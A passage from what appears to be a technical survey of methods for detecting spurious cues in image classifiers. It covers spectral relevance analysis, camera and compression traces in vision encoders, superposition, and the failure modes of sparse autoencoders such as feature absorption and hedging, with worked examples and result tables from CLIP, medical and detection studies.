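| Follicles | stage of growth | size | 76% and 63% |

The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy is known for finding source tags. But every image in this dataset had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. For one of the rare groups, six of the 30 images SpRAy picked out were correct.

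Delzer and Bender suggest that the tiny groups were an important reason for the failures, but judging by their results, a subtle cue seems to cause trouble even without imbalance. In the asymmetric tissue dataset, the healthy images came from the two hospitals in equal numbers, but the labels for these two groups were only 71% and 65% correct, compared with at least 98% for the corresponding groups in Squares.

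Some of the clusters reflected other properties of the images. SpRAy grouped together a few tissue images that had a black bar across them, all from the healthy class. In the Blond dataset, it grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these clusters as distractions because they prevented SpRAy from recovering the intended groups. They might be useful discoveries for someone looking for unknown cues, but nobody tested whether the networks relied on the bar or the background.

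Getting usable labels also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never succeeded, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heatmaps. They also had to try different layers, because the background brightness in Squares was clearest in a middle layer, while most of the other cues they recovered were clearest near the end of the network. Heatmaps that looked sensible did not necessarily produce good clusters.

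They then used the labels to correct the networks. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, for two of the four methods that need such labels. One retrains the last layer on balanced images, and the other penalizes sensitivity along the cue's concept activation vector.

| Dataset | Before correction | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, SpRAy labels | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, SpRAy labels |
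|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

SpRAy's labels gave a worse result than the true labels in 14 of 20 comparisons across the four methods and these five datasets. For the follicles, the penalty with SpRAy's labels made the network less accurate.

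Small differences in this table mean little. Outside the follicle dataset, each rare group had only two validation images, so one image changed that group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points. This made it hard to choose the best of many corrected networks. With SpRAy's labels for Smiling, one of the leading candidates was about as good as the best network corrected with true labels, but the researchers chose a worse one because of mislabelled validation images.

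A fifth method, which used no group labels, had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. It alters each image until the prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The teacher in the experiment was another network, trained on balanced data, but in practice it would be an expert, who might recognise an unexpected cue from the alterations.

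### Cues that people cannot see

People can spot a tag or a blurred background once they look at the right images, but other cues remain hidden even then. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks encode how a photograph was taken and processed. It covers 47 vision encoders, which turn images into embeddings for use in other tasks.

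To test whether embeddings carry traces of image processing, they saved each ImageNet picture at one of six levels of JPEG compression and trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the picture's embedding. They did the same for sharpening and resizing. With embeddings from the best vision-language models, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on all three, although the changes were often too small to see.

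Testing whether encoders detect the camera takes more care, because people photograph different things with different cameras. A classifier could identify a camera popular with birdwatchers by recognising birds. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject, and used different photographers for training and testing. A linear classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every vision-language model, and more than 30% with some. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

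These results show that the encoders encode the traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, also examined how much recognition depends on them. They gave each test picture the class of the training pictures with the most similar embeddings, under two arrangements:

1. Training pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture, and all other pictures have a different one.
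2. Training pictures of the correct class have a different compression, and all other pictures have the same one as the test picture.

If compression has no influence, accuracy is the same in both. If accuracy is 80% in the first and 76% in the second, the distraction score is 4 points.

The camera experiment used 730 pairs of photographs taken by Ramos and colleagues. Each pair shows the same scene, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task was to find a photograph's partner among pictures of other scenes. The distraction score is the difference in success between two versions of this task, one where the pictures of other scenes come from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched and one where they come from the other type.

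For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a linear classifier identified the compression level with 37.3% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The distraction score was 2.7 points for compression, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for the type of camera. So the network encoded compression fairly well but relied on it only slightly, even in a setup designed to make compression misleading. The distraction scores come from comparisons between embeddings, not from the network's class scores.

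Stojnić and colleagues suspected that networks learn these traces because the traces help predict the class. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of its pictures compressed with that setting, using a random setting for the rest. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

When the settings were entirely random, the classifier could barely identify the compression level. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the classifier became more accurate and the distraction score rose. With strong links, the networks did worse on ordinary test pictures but better on test pictures with the same link. This is good evidence that a hidden link in the training data is enough to create the shortcut.

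The links in the original data are much weaker than the planted links that clearly changed the networks. On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, the association between class and JPEG setting is 0.047 in ImageNet. Planting a link in a given share of the pictures produces an association about equal to that share, and the links that clearly changed the networks were planted in at least 20% of the pictures, which gives roughly 0.2 or more. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of how such a cue can arise than of how much existing ImageNet classifiers depend on one.

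Camera settings can be more strongly associated with what a picture shows. In a web collection of captioned photographs, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on selections with stronger or weaker associations of this kind, and found that the camera interfered more with the networks' predictions when the association was stronger.

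Example images would probably not reveal any of this. The top pictures for a unit that responds to a particular kind of compression might show a teapot, a lizard and a bus, and a person would conclude that the unit has no clear meaning. The result could be worse if the trace accompanies a subject. The top pictures for a long focal length might mostly show football, and the person would name the unit after the sport. A heatmap wouldn't help much either, because compression affects the whole picture.

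The trace may be spread across several units, since the linear classifiers used weighted combinations of an embedding's entries. A name such as "JPEG quality" could also be too narrow. The networks trained with a planted link to JPEG settings also became better at encoding resizing and camera manufacturer, which suggests that they had become sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

Researchers found these cues by controlling the processing themselves, reading the camera data stored with the photographs, and taking the same picture with two cameras. In each of these tests, the tester already suspects the camera or the file format. Most image datasets no longer include the camera data, so even that tester may have nothing to compare the activations with.

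## Theory: why units mix features and what a sparse autoencoder changes

Some units respond to unrelated things. Channel 350 of VGG-16, for example, responds to both cars and reptile scales. One possible reason is that networks use more features than a layer has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store the extra features as overlapping directions, so that one unit helps represent several features. The paper calls this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the separate directions.

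### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features (fence, lettering and water) as directions 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for three colours. Suppose also that the logit for "safe" is twice the activation of the lettering direction, because many pictures of safes have a watermark. The logit then has a weight of −1 on unit 1 and 1.73 on unit 2.

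| Picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Safe" logit from unit 1 | "Safe" logit from unit 2 | "Safe" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fence | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| lettering | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| water | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| lettering and water | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. Network dissection considers only the strongest activations, so it would label unit 1 "fence" and unit 2 "lettering". Neither unit would get the label "water", although the layer encodes water just as well as the other two features.

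Channel attributions are also misleading. The "fence" unit contributes a quarter of the logit for the picture with lettering alone, and all of it for the picture with lettering and water, because the water cancels the "lettering" unit's activation. Someone ranking channels by their contributions would conclude that the network predicted "safe" because there was no fence.

The next layer can still recover the features by computing the activation of each direction. For the picture of water, the water direction has activation 1 and the other two have −0.5. This −0.5 is called interference, and replacing negative numbers with zero removes it. When lettering and water appear together, their directions have activation 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features appear at full strength, they cancel out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the activations identify the features only if at most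 two are present. For example, a fence at strength 1/3 produces the same activations as a fence at strength 1 with lettering and water at 2/3.

Superposition therefore works best when each feature is rare. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two units and recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important. They stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time.

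Larger layers have more room. If a layer has d units and stores n features as directions of length 1, the largest overlap between two directions, measured by cosine similarity without its sign, is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This minimum is 0.5 for three features in two units, but only about 0.02 for 16,384 features in 2,048 units. Most arrangements don't reach the minimum, but a large layer can still hold many more features than it has units, with little interference between them.

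It is less certain how much real image classifiers do this. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what their toy results imply for real networks. Activations in the final layer of ResNet-50 are never negative, which rules out this exact triangle but not other ways of sharing units. The rotation test also showed that units match concepts better than random directions do, so the mixing is far from complete.

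### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. The SAE turns a layer's activations a into a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild a from it:

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

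‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages activating many latents, and λ sets its strength. Many versions keep every column of D at length 1, because otherwise halving z and doubling D would halve the penalty without making z any sparser. A top-k SAE has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest latents for each image.

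In the triangle example, an SAE can have three latents, one for each direction. For the picture with lettering alone, the encoder computes 1 for lettering and −0.5 for each of the other two. ReLU sets those two to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. For lettering and water together, the encoder activates the two correct latents, but at half strength.

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 1 and one feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this shrinkage. The calculations below ignore it.

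A latent's contribution to a logit is easy to calculate in the last layer before the class scores. It is the latent's activation times w·d, where w is the vector of the units' weights for the class and d is the latent's direction. The logit is the sum of these contributions over all latents, plus constants and a term from the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

### Earlier kinds of dictionary learning

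SAEs were not the first method to find concepts that nobody had named. ACE (2019) does so by clustering the activations of image segments, and CRAFT (2023) by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of crops from images of a class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat these methods and SAEs as forms of dictionary learning. All of them approximate a table of activations A by a product:

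A ≈ UV

Each row of A holds the activations for one image, crop or segment. Each row of V is a concept's direction, and U records how strongly each concept is present. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

| Method | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (clustering) | each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | every segment belongs to one concept |
| Principal component analysis | the directions in V are at right angles | no more concepts than units |
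| CRAFT (non-negative matrix factorisation) | no negative numbers in U or V | concepts add up and never cancel |
| SAE | an encoder computes U, and most of its entries are zero | there can be many more concepts than units |

The component search by Neuhaus and colleagues belongs to this family. Spectral relevance analysis also finds cues without a named concept, but it does so by clustering heatmaps.

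SAEs differ from earlier concept-extraction methods mainly in scale. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, 2025) trained SAEs on 1.2 million images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 8 to 32 times as many latents as the layer had units. For a layer of 2,048 units, that would be 16,384 to 65,536 latents. ACE and CRAFT usually extract a few dozen concepts from one class at a time.

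An SAE can give each feature in the triangle its own latent because it has more directions than the layer has units, a property called overcompleteness. Principal component analysis can't do this because its directions must be at right angles, and a two-unit layer has room for only two. Overcompleteness also makes sparsity necessary, because three directions in two units can rebuild the same activations in many ways. The sparsity penalty selects one that uses little total activation.

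When an SAE is trained across classes, a single latent can reveal every class in which a cue appears, much as channel 361 led from safes to whistles and mops. But a cue that is common in one class may be very rare overall. Only around 200 hummingbird pictures show a whole feeder, or one in 6,000 training images if we ignore feeders in other classes, so reconstructing them well does little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

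### When merging a cue with its object lowers the loss

Sparsity can also make an SAE combine a spurious feature with the object it accompanies. Let h and t be perpendicular directions for "horse" and "tag", each with strength 1. A fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, and no other pictures do.

If the horse and the tag each have their own latent, a tagged horse activates both at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2 before multiplying by λ. The SAE could instead have one latent for horses and another with the merged direction (h + t)/√2, which also has length 1. The merged latent alone reconstructs a tagged horse with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

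| Dictionary | Horse without tag | Horse with tag | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse; tag | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |
| horse; horse and tag merged | 1 | 1.41 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 1.08 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every picture perfectly, so the merged one has the lower loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version in which the dictionary entries need not have length 1. Dropping that requirement here would lower the merged average to 1.0. The paper also shows that the loss falls steadily as the two features merge, so training can reach the merged dictionary gradually.

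They then trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features at right angles to each other. One feature appeared only when another did, and in a fifth of those cases, like the tag. The SAE merged them. The latent for the more common feature switched off whenever the rarer one was present. The other latent's encoder responded only to the rarer feature, but that latent's direction contained both.

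In the horse example, the merged latent would activate when there is a tag, but its direction would also include the horse. A person looking at the images that activate it most would see tagged horses and might label it "horse", missing the tag.

Even someone who noticed the tag could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on it. Suppose the horse direction has a weight of 3 for the class "horse" and the tag direction has a weight of 0. A tagged horse then has a logit of 3. Switching off the merged latent removes both features, and the logit falls to 0. The classifier seems to depend entirely on the tag, but erasing the tag from the photograph would leave the logit at 3. Switching off a latent therefore can't replace editing the image.

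### Pictures of the tag alone

Pictures with a tag and no horse make merging more expensive. The merged latent can't produce a tag without also producing a horse. Its best attempt is half of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Merging saves 0.59λ on every tagged horse, so if the SAE has only two latents for these features, separate latents have a lower loss when, roughly,

0.5 × (pictures of the tag alone) > 0.59λ × (pictures of tagged horses)

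With λ = 0.1, this requires about one picture of the tag alone for every eight tagged horses.

The formula compares complete merging with none, but an SAE can also merge features partially. When Chanin and colleagues let the rarer feature appear alone in 5% of its occurrences, the SAE still partly merged the two. The common feature's latent had an activation of 1.00 when that feature was alone and 0.67 when both were present. By contrast, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an SAE with one latent for each feature learned both correctly when the second feature appeared in 20% of the inputs with the first feature and 10% of those without it. The second feature appeared alone more often than with the first, because most inputs did not contain the first.

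Pictures of the tag alone offer less protection against a merged latent if the SAE has spare latents. With three latents (horse, tag and the merged direction), it can rebuild every picture exactly and still lower its sparsity penalty on tagged horses. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, warns that a wider dictionary may therefore add common combinations before it adds rare individual features. In the horse example, the SAE would have a clean tag latent, but that latent would not activate on tagged horses. Someone who examined only the latents active on horse pictures would not find it.

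An SAE should separate a cue more easily when the cue appears with several objects. For example, a latent that merges the watermark with a safe would poorly reconstruct the activations for images of watermarked whistles. But a large SAE could still learn a different merged latent for each class.

### Top-k and narrow dictionaries

An SAE can still merge correlated features when the L1 penalty is replaced with a fixed number k of active latents, because a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two and leaves room for another latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average, and an SAE limited to an average of five active latents per input. The trained SAE mixed correlated features and had a lower reconstruction error than a dictionary of the correct features under the same limit (2.73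 versus 4.88).

The SAE learned the true features with the correct average of 11. With 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. Nobody knows the right number for a real image classifier, and a lower reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary is better.

An SAE with too few latents also merges features, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. If an SAE has one latent for horses and none for tags, it can reduce its reconstruction error by adding a little of the tag to the horse latent. When a fifth of the horses have tags, the best direction contains 0.24 parts tag for every part horse. Chanin and colleagues found a ratio of about a quarter in an experiment with artificial features at the same rate. This latent would look like an ordinary horse latent, so an apparent core feature could contain a hidden cue.

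The classifier itself may also have merged the features. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network without enough room for two correlated features stored only their combination, (a + b)/√2. They tested pairs that always appeared together, a stronger correlation than the one between horses and tags. If a classifier stores only the combination in some layer, no SAE trained on that layer can separate the two features.

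### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several latents share what a person would call one feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the example of a bird's striped belly, which may split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Splitting can make a cue seem less important. If a tag adds 3 to the logit in a fifth of the pictures, its average contribution is 0.6. If four latents each cover a quarter of the tagged pictures, each contributes only 0.15 on average and may rank too low for anyone to inspect.

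There may be no correct level of detail at which to stop splitting features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE from a language model. The second SAE broke down a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its direction, as when the horse latent switches off for tagged horses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent in a language model's SAE that activated on words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

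In an image classifier, a "snow" latent might not activate on pictures of huskies in snow because a "husky in snow" latent activates instead. Counting the husky pictures that activate the snow latent would then greatly underestimate how often huskies appear in snow. Wider dictionaries tend to have more absorption, while narrower ones tend to have more hedging.

### Features that are not single directions

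An SAE describes each feature by a direction and a strength, which doesn't suit every property of an image. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. If a network stores hue as a circle, an SAE has to cover it with several latents, each for a range of colours. A person might then mistake one continuous feature for several separate ones.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses how an SAE divides its latents among features that span several dimensions. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the features occupy separate dimensions, the total loss is the sum of each feature's loss weighted by how often that feature occurs. If extra latents keep reducing the loss on a common feature, the SAE could therefore use latents for it that would otherwise represent a rare cue.

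A single latent is also limited in which images it can pick out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* that a latent with a ReLU encoder divides the space of activations in two along a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose the activations for sharp, slightly blurred and very blurred images lie in that order along a line. One latent can respond to the very blurred images, or to all the blurred ones, but not to the slightly blurred ones alone. Combining several latents can isolate them, but then no single latent corresponds to the concept a person is looking for.

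### Encoding without reliance

The SAE's loss measures how well it rebuilds the activations, regardless of how the classifier uses them. A feature such as a patient's sex in the chest X-ray networks can therefore get a latent even though the predictions hardly depend on it.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose background brightness and a tag are equally common and have directions at right angles. Brightness has strength 3 and a weight of 0 for every class. The tag has strength 0.3 and a weight of 10 for "horse", so it adds 3 to that class's logit.

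| Feature | Strength | Error if the SAE leaves it out | Effect on the "horse" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | 3 | 3² = 9 | 0 |
| tag | 0.3 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

Leaving out brightness adds 100 times as much reconstruction error as leaving out the tag, so an SAE with only one latent available would learn brightness. The tag's 3 points would then come from the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct, and no ranking of its latents would reveal them.

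## Spurious cues reported from sparse autoencoders trained on vision models

An SAE latent can represent a cue that the classifier ignores, so a report of a spurious latent needs both example images that identify the cue and a test of whether predictions depend on it. Most published reports include the example images, but fewer include the test.

### Hands and chest drains

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, rely on example images alone. They studied Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects and takes its class names from text. They trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream, the running set of activations that each transformer layer reads and adds to. They describe latents from the fourth layer of the detector's decoder but don't state the dictionary size. For each latent, they collected the 64 candidate boxes that activated it most in COCO's validation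 set of everyday photographs. A person then named what the boxes had in common.

One latent that responded to hands was often active when the detector predicted a handheld object, such as a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was missing or hard to make out. Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest that the detector sometimes uses the hand as a shortcut. This is plausible, but they don't report how often it happens. Photographs of phones often show someone holding them, so the latent would often be active during phone predictions even if the detector ignored hands. Their software can change activations during a prediction, but they don't report switching this latent off.

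*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to judge the latents of an SAE trained on embeddings of chest X-ray patches. The classifier was meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but every patient with the condition in the training data also had a chest drain. For each latent, an agent received the five training X-rays with the strongest activation, with the active patches highlighted. The agent's instructions described the link between drains and diagnoses and the risk that the classifier would detect the treatment instead of the disease. The agent was therefore confirming a known cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had already listed chest drains as a shortcut for pneumothorax, and Zech and colleagues described the same danger in 2018.

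### Changing a latent

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat a latent's name as a hypothesis and test it by changing the latent's activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that a coherent set of example images doesn't show that a latent affects the output.

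Their test encodes the activations x of an image patch, changes the activation of one latent, and decodes the result. It then adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changes. The new activations are

x′ = x + (z′ − z) d

where z is the latent's original activation, z′ is its new one and d is its direction. If a latent has activation 3 and we set it to 0, the patch moves by −3 along d.

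They applied this to layer 11 of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, the second of which was trained on images without captions. The CLIP SAE had 24,576 latents. To find a latent, a user selects part of a picture, such as a bird's wing, and looks at example images for the latents most active there. Suppressing a "blue feathers" latent changed the prediction for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" latent in DINOv2 changed the label of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water" and had little effect on the rest of the scene.

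Neither of these features is spurious, since blue feathers are part of the blue jay and the second network was supposed to label sand. Stevens and colleagues also show selected examples and report no success rate. Their work is relevant because others could apply its test to a suspicious latent, such as the one for hands.

They contrast this test with TCAV, which they say can't show that a concept drives a decision. This overstates the difference, since a TCAV score measures the effect of a small change along a direction. In 2020, Anders and colleagues also removed whole concept directions from a network, which is nearly the same operation as suppressing a latent. The SAE has two practical advantages. Nobody has to collect pictures of the concept first, and the latent's activation indicates how much to remove from each patch.

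Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, applied this kind of test to spurious cues. They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on every layer of a CLIP model and used two standard datasets: Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female and the cue was blond hair.

They used the cue labels to choose latents, then set the chosen latents to zero. They chose every latent whose average activation was higher on pictures with the cue than on pictures without it by at least a threshold, which they tuned on validation images.

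| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | After, if other groups may lose up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

The first gains are small. Every CelebA figure is a multiple of 1/180, so the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% may amount to six pictures. Joseph and colleagues also report the best SAE for each layer, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would with a single SAE chosen in advance. The second set of gains is more convincing evidence that CLIP relies on these cues, but other groups did worse. In both cases the researchers knew the cue before they looked at any latent.

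The same method worked better against written words. CLIP can mistake a picture of something else for a tiger if the word "tiger" is written on it. Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary pictures with copies that had added words, and found 495 latents in the last layer that responded to the words. Switching these latents off raised accuracy on three collections of such pictures from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, and lowered it by 0.7 percentage points on ordinary pictures. This weakness was also already known, as Goh and colleagues had demonstrated it in a 2021 study of individual CLIP neurons.

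### Latents that contribute too much

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) come closest to using an SAE to search for unknown cues. They trained top-k SAEs with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active at a time, on several CLIP models. The SAEs reconstruct the class token after the last transformer block. The class token is an extra set of activations that the network carries alongside the image patches and turns into the image's embedding.

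CLIP scores a class by the cosine similarity y between the embedding of the image and the embedding of the class name. Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much latent j contributes to this score as

Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

where aⱼ is the latent's activation and ∂y/∂aⱼ is the rate at which the score changes with it. As a check, they switched off the ten latents with the highest estimates, one after another. The score fell faster than when they ranked the latents by how well their directions matched the class name.

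They then searched for failures in one CLIP model, using a fifth of the ImageNet training pictures:

1. For each class and latent, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of R over about 200 pictures of the class.
2. They selected pictures from other classes that nevertheless scored highly for this class.
3. They flagged a latent if its contribution on such a picture was more than three standard deviations above the mean, or (R − μ)/σ > 3, and if it was active on at least ten of the pictures.
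4. They inspected the flagged latents by hand.

This produced 232 failures, but most involved language. In 76 cases the class name had two meanings, such as "crane", and in 78 it was a compound, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 involved text in the image. The remaining 57 were spurious visual correlations.

The third step flags rare cues more easily than common ones. If a cue appears in a share p of a class's pictures and contributes the same amount each time, then (R − μ)/σ for a picture of the cue alone equals √((1 − p)/p), which exceeds 3 only if p is below 10%. The value would be 2.4 for the whole bird feeders in 15% of the hummingbird pictures, and 1 for a cue in half the pictures. A common cue could still be flagged if the latent is more active when the object is missing, as it may be when the feeder fills the picture. But the search is poorly suited to cues as common as the water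 behind boats.

The evidence that models rely on the 57 cues comes from real photographs that contain the cue and belong to another class, but still score highly for the cue's class. Spurious ImageNet uses similar evidence. When Dreyer and colleagues compared CLIP models, they added 50 cues from Neuhaus and colleagues to their own. Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings confused these photographs with the real class more often than CLIP did when it used the class names. Longer class descriptions helped with ambiguous words but made no measurable difference for the spurious correlations.

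A separate search for strongly activating latents that matched none of the about 21,000 class names in ImageNet-21k found latents for clip art, video-game graphics, car logos, captions and watermarks. This shows that CLIP encodes these features, but not that any class depends on them, because the search used activation instead of contribution.

### Red skin and melanoma

The same paper's most thorough test of a single cue concerns skin cancer. The researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images, to separate melanoma from other lesions in ISIC 2019. They trained the SAE on a larger set that also included images from the 2020 and 2024 collections.

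Two of the latents that contributed most to the "not melanoma" score responded to a red or pink hue, which the researchers judged to be part of the background. To test the hue's effect, they doubled each pixel's red value, capped at the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness therefore pushed predictions towards "not melanoma", which is dangerous because it leads to missed melanomas.

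It is less clear that the cue is spurious. The edit reddens both the lesion and the skin around it, and some melanomas are themselves red. The attempt to correct the classifier also leaves the question open. The researchers calculated the difference between the average embedding of images that activated the latent strongly and that of images that activated it weakly, then added random amounts of this difference to the training embeddings. After retraining, extra redness lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. But the latent now counted in favour of melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if it reflects the colour of the lesion. The latent may well respond to redness in both the lesion and the surrounding skin, in which case it mixes a core feature with a spurious one.

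The correction used an older tool, the pattern-based concept activation vector, which is a difference between two averages. The latent contributed by sorting the pictures into two groups, which a person would otherwise have had to do.

### Graffiti, bird feeders and concept circuits

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) report that their method finds spurious correlations automatically, without human annotation. Their two examples, from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, are graffiti as a cue for "freight car" and bird feeders as a cue for "hummingbird".

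These concepts come from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary related to an SAE. The paper uses SAEs only for comparison. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in the network, while a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer's MLP (the part of the layer that processes each patch separately) and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and the MLPs in later layers. The transcoder's dictionary has 6,144 features.

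Because a feature's output goes to known layers, one can compute its influence on a later feature from the transcoder's weights without running any images. The raw weight from feature s to feature t is the dot product of everything s writes into the layers before t with the vector t uses to read its input. A raw weight can be large between features that never appear together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active. A raw weight of 2 between features active together 10% of the time becomes 0.2, while a raw weight of 0.5 between features active together 60% of the time becomes 0.3. They call the resulting graph of concepts a global concept circuit.

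The search for spurious correlations has two steps:

1. Find the feature with the most influence on the logit of the class. This is the target.
2. Measure how often every earlier feature is active together with the target on images of the class, taken from ImageNet and two other datasets. Features with a high weight but low co-activation count as spurious.

Features with high co-activation count as causal if their weight is high and as irrelevant to the decision if it is low. The bird feeder has high weight but low co-activation, because it matters to the network but appears in a minority of hummingbird pictures.

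The scheme sorts features by frequency, which doesn't determine whether a feature is spurious. For example, ice hockey players appear in most pictures of the class "puck" and networks rely on them, so the scheme would presumably call them causal even though they are spurious. A core feature that is only sometimes visible, such as the underside of a bird's wing, could be labeled spurious. High weight with low co-activation is also the pattern that the researchers attribute to interference between unrelated features. Multiplying by co-activation reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

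The claim that no human annotation is needed is partly right. Nobody has to list concepts or label backgrounds, and the ranking is automatic. But the images still need class labels, and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a person has to interpret the concepts, for instance by looking at the example images to see that a feature stands for graffiti. Chen and colleagues present only two classes, so we don't know how often the flagged features are spurious.

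They tested whether the network relies on highly weighted features in general, but did not edit pictures of freight cars or switch off the graffiti feature. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they set the ten earlier features with the highest weights to their average activations. The transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, compared with 66% when they did the same to random features. So the network tends to use features with high weights, but this doesn't show that it uses any particular one.

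On Waterbirds, they did intervene to test what the classifier, a linear one on top of CLIP, relied on. They traced which features contributed to predictions on pictures with water backgrounds and on pictures with land backgrounds, then averaged out every feature that appeared in only one of the two sets. One of the methods they compared was SpLiCE, from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which describes a CLIP embedding as a mixture of a few concepts from a fixed vocabulary.

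| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| no change | 98% | 48% |
| SAE | 99% | 53% |
| SAE, batch top-k version | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |

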